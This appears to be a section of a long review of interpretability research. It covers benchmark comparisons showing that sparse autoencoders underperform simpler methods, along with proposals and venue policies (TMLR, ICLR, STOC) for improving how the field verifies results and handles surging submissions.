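Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), trained probes in four conditions in which ordinary probes might perform poorly: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. If an SAE had already separated the model's activations into meaningful concepts, a probe that used its features should have needed less data. SAE probes outperformed ordinary ones on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes and choosing the best did not consistently improve the results. This comparison was sensible because a method that wins on a few datasets by luck won't much help a researcher who has to choose a method in advance.

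*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept and for steering a model, which means changing its internal values so that it writes about the concept. Anthropic had popularized steering with an SAE by strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude kept bringing up the bridge. AxBench covers two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from descriptions of SAE features. The supervised methods could learn from 144 labeled examples per concept.

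For steering, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. AxBench combines the ratings as

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. A method that forces the bridge into every sentence therefore scores zero if the answer is gibberish.

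Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. Concepts were detected best by methods such as subtracting the average internal values for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task. The paper also introduced a new method that did well on both, so its authors had some interest in the outcome. But the averaging method was older, and it also beat SAEs.

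The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger, Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues, covers more of the field, with two tracks, four tasks and five models. The first track tests methods for finding the circuit for a task by measuring how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behavior. Methods that estimate each component's importance from gradients, or learn which components to keep, did best.

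In the second track, researchers specify a variable that the model might use, such as the order of the names in the "Mary" and "John" task. Each method identifies where the model may represent the variable, and the benchmark tests that location by patching it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, while SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary dimensions.

DAS, which Geiger helped develop, trains its directions to produce the exact effect this track measures, and the dispute over subspaces showed that such an effect can be misleading. The result therefore supports the claim that SAEs offer no advantage for this task more strongly than the claim that DAS finds the true mechanism.

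ICML published all three comparisons in 2025.

### The replies

One reply to AxBench is that it tested badly labeled features. Language models had written the descriptions of the SAE features, so an SAE could contain a good feature for baseball and still fail because the feature's description was wrong.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled SAE features by matching them to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts. A feature could be labeled "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive elsewhere. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but prompting still worked better.

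This shows that AxBench underestimated what some SAE features can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best 50 matches, after filtering out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. AxBench had sampled concepts much more broadly. Their procedure also needs labeled data, which removes one of the main reasons to use an SAE instead of a supervised method.

Another reply is that SAEs can be trained better. TopK made sparsity easier to control, and Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead features even in very large SAEs. The artificial-data test partly supports this reply, because TopK recovered far more true features than the other designs. But Heap and colleagues also used TopK, so better training does not by itself fix the problem with readability scores.

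Defenders can also argue that detection and steering are the wrong tasks for judging SAEs. A supervised probe finds a concept the researcher already has in mind, whereas an SAE might reveal one nobody thought to look for. None of the three ICML comparisons tests this directly, because each starts with a known concept or task.

After Jørgensen and Hansen's paper came out, Christopher Potts, a coauthor of AxBench, answered this argument with a rap song mocking both SAEs and rival methods, then published detailed notes on the lyrics as *Methodological disaster zone* (2026). Potts points out that an SAE has a fixed number of features and that nobody has shown it reliably finds the most general or common concepts in a model. If a concept is missing from the SAE, the researcher doesn't know whether it is also missing from the model. Potts also estimates that reproducing the computing for Google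 DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs would cost at least $200,000, and thinks that many small supervised models would often be cheaper.

The artificial-data results weaken the strongest form of the discovery argument. If an SAE finds mainly common features, the rare ones it tends to miss may include the unexpected concepts that a safety researcher most wants to know about. An SAE can still be useful for generating hypotheses even if it finds only some concepts, provided that researchers test each one afterwards. For example, Bricken and colleagues tested a feature that responded to Arabic script and found that removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

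### What the dates show

The timing gives some support to the view that conferences accepted a run of new SAE designs and asked for serious comparisons only after SAEs had gone out of fashion. ICLR accepted the paper by Cunningham and colleagues in 2024 based on its readable features and patching results, more than a year before the ICML comparisons. In August 2024, Potts complained publicly that the field was converging on SAEs without a record of empirical success.

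New designs and criticism often appeared at the same meetings. The board-game paper at NeurIPS 2024 included networks with random weights as a comparison, and SAEs recovered much more structure from the trained ones. ICLR 2025 gave the TopK paper an oral presentation and also accepted a paper arguing that SAEs do not find one canonical set of features. ICML 2025 accepted both a paper on a new design called Matryoshka and the paper reporting negative probing results. Neel Nanda was a coauthor of both ICML papers and of the ICLR critique, so some of the strongest criticism came from people who were also building SAEs.

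The dates fit the more favorable reading better. The main ICML comparisons came 14 months after ICLR 2024, and ICLR published the random-network results about two years after its 2024 conference. As in the fact-editing dispute, conferences were willing to publish striking negative findings about a popular method.

The critical papers circulated as preprints before they were formally published. AxBench and the random-network paper appeared in January 2025, and the probing paper followed in February. Potts thinks most negative evaluations had little influence until prominent SAE researchers began to express doubts. Accepting critical papers is also easier than asking every author of a new SAE to run the same controls. In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues were still proposing random baselines as a minimum check for new designs, which suggests that reviewers did not routinely require them.

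## Proposals to change how the field checks its results

Large conferences write their review rules for all machine learning papers, so researchers who wanted random baselines for every new sparse autoencoder had no way to require them. Some researchers have therefore proposed new ways of checking interpretability work, mostly after it is published. Editors and conference organizers have focused instead on the problem that reviewers receive more papers than they can check.

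### Review that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Martian, propose a system to run alongside peer review. It would consist of a website for results that don't fit in papers, guidelines that researchers draw from the discussions there, and a record of the evidence each claim depends on.

The website would hold critiques, replications, failed experiments and half-finished results. Researchers already produce these but scatter them across forums, chat servers and social media. One of the paper's examples is the forum comment that reported the causal scrubbing results for the "Mary" and "John" circuit. The commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers, and a reader who finds only the ICLR paper won't see them. On the proposed site, the result would have its own page and code, and other people could continue the work. Such a site could also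 have linked the ICLR paper on patching subspaces to the reply it does not cite.

Volunteers would do all this. Lan and colleagues hope to attract them with public profiles that credit people for reviews, replications and small corrections. They admit that the platform has no users yet, and their main evidence that people would take part is that LessWrong readers already check each other's posts. But those readers choose posts that interest them, and the field's specialists already have plenty to review, so a dull paper may get no more attention on the platform than it does now.

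A site open to everyone would also attract spam, so users could choose to see only comments from verified experts. Those users would miss the views of outsiders, which interpretability has often lacked.

Each proposed guideline would have a page where researchers debate it and cite experiments for and against it. The examples so far are mostly familiar advice, such as running a method on a random network or retraining a sparse autoencoder to see whether it learns the same features. Such a list could still help a conference reviewer from another field. Lan and colleagues compare the proposal to GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to rate the certainty of evidence. They have no evidence yet that guidelines would make interpretability papers more accurate.

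Authors would link a claim to the particular plots, experiments and assumptions behind it, which is more specific than a list of references. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. For example, the studies that used successful edits to confirm where a model stores a fact assumed that such edits are evidence of location. If those studies had all linked to that assumption, the system could have warned their readers in January 2023, though somebody would have had to write the assumption down first.

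Lan and colleagues want AI agents to do much of the tracing. The closest evidence that agents can do it is *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, in which Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent retrieved code for 87 of the papers and reported 609 discrepancies in those, a median of seven per paper. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial.

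These error rates cover the problems the agent reported, not the ones it missed. The method is best suited to finding mismatches between a paper and its code. A code audit would not have settled the dispute over group multiplication, because the teams disagreed about what the results meant.

### Auditing an imagined paper

Lan and colleagues illustrate their guidelines with an imagined paper about a model that reads short patient descriptions and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. The imagined researchers take a description that mentions chest pressure and pain spreading to the arm, and replace these symptoms with other realistic phrases. They then patch in the model's internal values from the original description and conclude that the components with the largest effect do the reasoning.

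The auditors collect the exact model, code and random seeds and read a sample of the prompts. They confirm that the altered descriptions are fluent and that the model does worse on them, then reproduce the main results with new prompts. The paper passes these checks but fails on its choice of measure, because it reports only the probability of "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the logit difference between "urgent" and a non-urgent answer, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or the opposite effect.

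The following invented figures show how the two measures can disagree. The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second.

| | "Urgent" | "Routine" | All other words | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered description | 20% | 30% | 50% | −0.41 |
| After the patch | 30% | 50% | 20% | −0.51 |

The patch makes "urgent" more likely only by taking probability away from irrelevant words, and "routine" becomes slightly more likely relative to "urgent". If the model could give only these two answers, both measures would always move in the same direction.

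Lan and colleagues would not let clinicians rely on the paper until its authors had repeated the work with a better measure, chosen in advance. This is sensible, but the logit difference can mislead too, as critics argued in the review of the "Mary" and "John" paper and in the subspace dispute, so authors would do better to report both measures.

The paper also lists ten general steps for auditing any patching study. They include trying other measures, prompts and random seeds, but not using a null model, which Lan and colleagues recommend elsewhere, or reporting results on individual prompts. A study could follow all ten steps and still report an average that hides large errors. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a "false sense of rigor". They want auditors to treat the guidelines as one consideration among many, and think nobody should trust an auditing system until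 researchers have tested it in practice.

They also built a small tool in which a language model checks an explanation of a circuit against ten criteria. A sample explanation of the "Mary" and "John" circuit met eight. The two it missed were repeating the analysis from several random starts and exploring ties when removing components. The tool is given only the written explanation, so a paper that described controls nobody had run would probably pass.

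### A journal that does not ask for novelty

The journal TMLR has already changed what reviewers judge. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers decide whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. Reviewers who are unsure whether readers would be interested should assume that they would. The editors avoid the words "novel", "significant" and "impactful", and they award separate certificates to papers they consider especially important. Readers can therefore see separate judgments of correctness and importance, which a conference combines in one decision.

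At TMLR, authors whose claims go beyond their evidence can either run more experiments or claim less. Claiming less takes little work and would have fixed the main fault in the two group-multiplication papers, which both claimed a complete explanation.

TMLR also publishes replications. A systematic study of how widely a result holds can qualify, but rerunning a paper's experiments as a class exercise does not. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* include a certificate for papers that reproduce earlier work and add new baselines or analysis. The journal can accept unoriginal work, but it should reject a paper that wrongly claims to be new. Language-processing researchers wanted something close to this when they complained about reinvented probes.

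At least three people review each paper, and they cannot see each other's reviews until all are in. Authors can revise the paper during the discussion, and the editor can make acceptance depend on further changes. At NeurIPS, by contrast, reviewers judge the original submission.

Lan and colleagues cite two interpretability papers from TMLR: the list of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, and a 2024 review of the field by Leonard Bereska and Stratis Gavves. Both received the journal's survey certificate. Neither mainly reports new experiments, so they are little help in judging how TMLR's reviewers handle a claimed circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the TMLR paper that NeurIPS invited for presentation in 2026, is a better example of the work the criteria should suit. But nobody seems to have compared how TMLR and a conference treat the same interpretability paper.

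Authors are using TMLR, which published just over 900 papers in 2024, up from 550 in 2023, according to *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). This growth is not evidence that the journal's papers contain fewer errors.

TMLR may also soon become less welcoming to modest but useful work, such as a careful replication of one circuit. Its editors announced in *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) that from January 2027 they will expect much more ambitious projects than they did a year or two ago, because AI lets researchers do more with the same effort. They will also ask authors how each paper fits into their wider research. The current guidelines tell reviewers to accept sound papers of modest significance, and it is hard to see how reviewers will follow both instructions.

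### Replication groups and a place for refutations

According to Lan and colleagues, Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety papers in one place. They cite no replication that the group has completed. A dedicated group would meet a need, because researchers get little credit for checking old results and reviewers rarely have time to rerun experiments. It would require its own staff and funding, and there is no evidence yet of how well this approach works.

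The field's completed replications have come from groups such as the researchers Anthropic invited to comment on *Toy Models of Superposition* and the teams that later disputed a paper. Replication cannot settle some of these disputes, because the critics of subspace patching and fact editing largely agreed with their opponents about the results but disagreed about how to interpret them.

*Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes giving critics a prominent place to publish papers that challenge earlier ones. It includes a sample critique of a paper that ICLR 2025 had chosen for an oral presentation. The track would add to conference reviewers' workload, since they would review its submissions.

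NeurIPS accepted the critique of fact editing as a spotlight even though it had no separate track for critiques, so the most striking refutations may not need one. A separate track would help narrower critiques more, such as the reply about subspaces, which seems never to have been formally reviewed. It could also lower the status of critical papers if main-track reviewers began sending them there.

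### Limits on submissions

Better criteria don't help much if reviewers have no time to apply them. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for ACL's conferences, reports in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) that submissions rose from 10,518 in January to 17,087 in May, while the number of qualified area chairs rose only from 1,415 to 1,424. The average load per area chair therefore rose from about seven papers to 12.

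Several venues now restrict authors in response. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone furthest.

| | ICLR 2027 | TMLR | STOC 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per author | 20 papers, but only one with no qualified reviewer among its authors | Two solo papers a year, or nine with nine authors each | Five papers |
| Do reviewers know who the authors are? | No | No, but TMLR will relax anonymity in January 2027 | Yes |
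| Papers rejected after review | Public, with names | Public, and authors choose whether to add their names | Public, with names |

TMLR introduced its quotas in June 2026, after single-author submissions grew 13-fold in a year. Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, designed them. The usual fixed limit per author counts a solo paper the same as a paper with 20 authors. Shah (2026) points out in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* that a senior researcher who reaches the limit can then block joint papers with junior coauthors who have submitted very little.

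Under Shah's rule, each author starts the year with a budget of 2. At TMLR's settings, a paper with a authors costs each of them

1 / (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/aᵖ).

TMLR set p to about 0.54 so that someone whose papers all have nine authors could submit nine a year. A solo paper then counts as 1 against its author's budget, a two-author paper counts as 0.59 against each author's, and a nine-author paper counts as 0.22. Reviewers and editors get twice the budget.

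An unscrupulous author could add people who did no work in order to submit more papers. Shah estimates the reward for doing so with a model in which the lead author of a paper with a authors gets

1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a)

of the credit. If p is 1, cost and credit fall at the same rate, so a lead author gains nothing by adding names. At TMLR's setting, the cost falls faster. Two solo papers earn 2 units of credit, while nine papers with eight extra names on each earn 9 × 0.35, or about 3.2. The eight people would use up their own budgets too, but this won't deter anyone who had no plans to submit to TMLR.

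TMLR gave up some protection against cheating to be more generous to large teams. The quota could also discourage negative results, because someone allowed only two solo papers a year will probably use them on more exciting work.

ICLR's limit of 20 papers per author will affect very few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. The limit of one paper for teams without a qualified reviewer matters more, because ICLR says about 20% of submissions in 2026 came from such teams. The organizers desk-rejected a quarter of these papers and accepted the rest at about half the rate for teams with a member on the program committee. The rule restricts a group whose papers are weaker on average, although the program chairs say that many were excellent.

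This rule treats interpretability researchers as new authors if they have no main-conference publication, even if they have years of forum posts and workshop papers. They can avoid the limit by adding an experienced coauthor, and the chairs acknowledge that this encourages people to offer their names for papers they didn't work on.

Limits can also make a conference reject papers unnecessarily. Li, Song and Zhang (2025) studied this problem using 11 years of ICLR data in *Accept More, Reject Less* and reported reducing unnecessary desk rejections by up to 19%.

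### Naming the authors of rejected papers

The program chairs of the Seoul interpretability workshop suggested naming authors after review, even if the venue rejects their paper. They hoped authors would take more care if anyone could see what they had submitted. The policy creates almost no work and is compatible with double-blind review because the names appear only after the decision.

ICLR has always named authors, but this did not prevent a large increase in submissions. It received about 60,000 for 2027, three times as many as for 2026, according to STOC. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived if ICLR had not named authors.

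Some authors seem not to have read what they submitted. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contain blank placeholders or statements that their results are made up. One includes a note that "All values are simulated placeholder results" and should be replaced. Shah cautions that such statements do not establish whether AI wrote the papers or whether anyone meant to deceive. Knowing that ICLR would publish their names did not make these authors check their papers. But Shah could find the papers because ICLR makes submissions public, which suggests that openness is more useful for catching bad papers than for deterring them.

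Public rejection harms newcomers much more than established researchers, because it may be one of the few things an employer finds about a student. Researchers may also become less willing to submit a negative result that reviewers might dismiss. TMLR's policy does less harm because researchers can stay anonymous when their papers are rejected. If they reveal their names, they cannot submit a revised version to the journal.

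### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC's organizers worry about authors who use AI to solve a problem they don't understand and then cannot answer questions at the conference. In its call for papers, STOC requires authors to post each paper publicly under their own names, disclose any substantial use of AI, and record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears.

STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors do not upload a video of their talk. The videos stay private. Reviewers do not have to watch them, but they can reject a paper because the talk is poor, whatever the paper's technical merits.

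The public list contained 1,665 papers in early November, about twice the number in each of the previous two years. The organizers had predicted 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The list predates the video deadline, so some papers may since have dropped out. STOC will not announce decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the rules improved the program.

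TMLR plans to interview some authors before sending their papers to reviewers, using an automated system to handle the volume. In a trial, Shah took ten submissions that were heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. TMLR reports that most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. This is good evidence that some authors do not understand the papers they submit, but the trial covered only papers that already looked bad. It did not measure how often an interview would wrongly stop a good paper, for example because the author was nervous or spoke little English.

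Recorded talks carry the same risk. Naming authors during review adds another risk, because reviewers at language-processing conferences gave higher scores to papers from elite institutions when they knew who wrote them. STOC's organizers think that named authors are more willing to stand behind their work and that names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. STOC grants exceptions on request, which may help some people who cannot appear on camera.

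Interpretability workshops could borrow the video requirement. A student who has run a patching experiment should be able to explain on video where the replacement values came from. But in the disputes over fact editing, subspaces and group multiplication, the authors understood their papers well and could have given good talks. A video requirement would have helped with those papers only if it had deterred enough careless submissions to give reviewers more time for the rest.

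STOC and ICLR apply their new rules, which the organizers call experiments, to everyone who submits, so it will be hard to separate the effect of a rule from everything else that changed that year. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomized test of a different policy at ICML in 2026. ICML randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned language models and others to a rule that allowed limited help from them. The choice of rule had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule reported at least one use that it prohibited.
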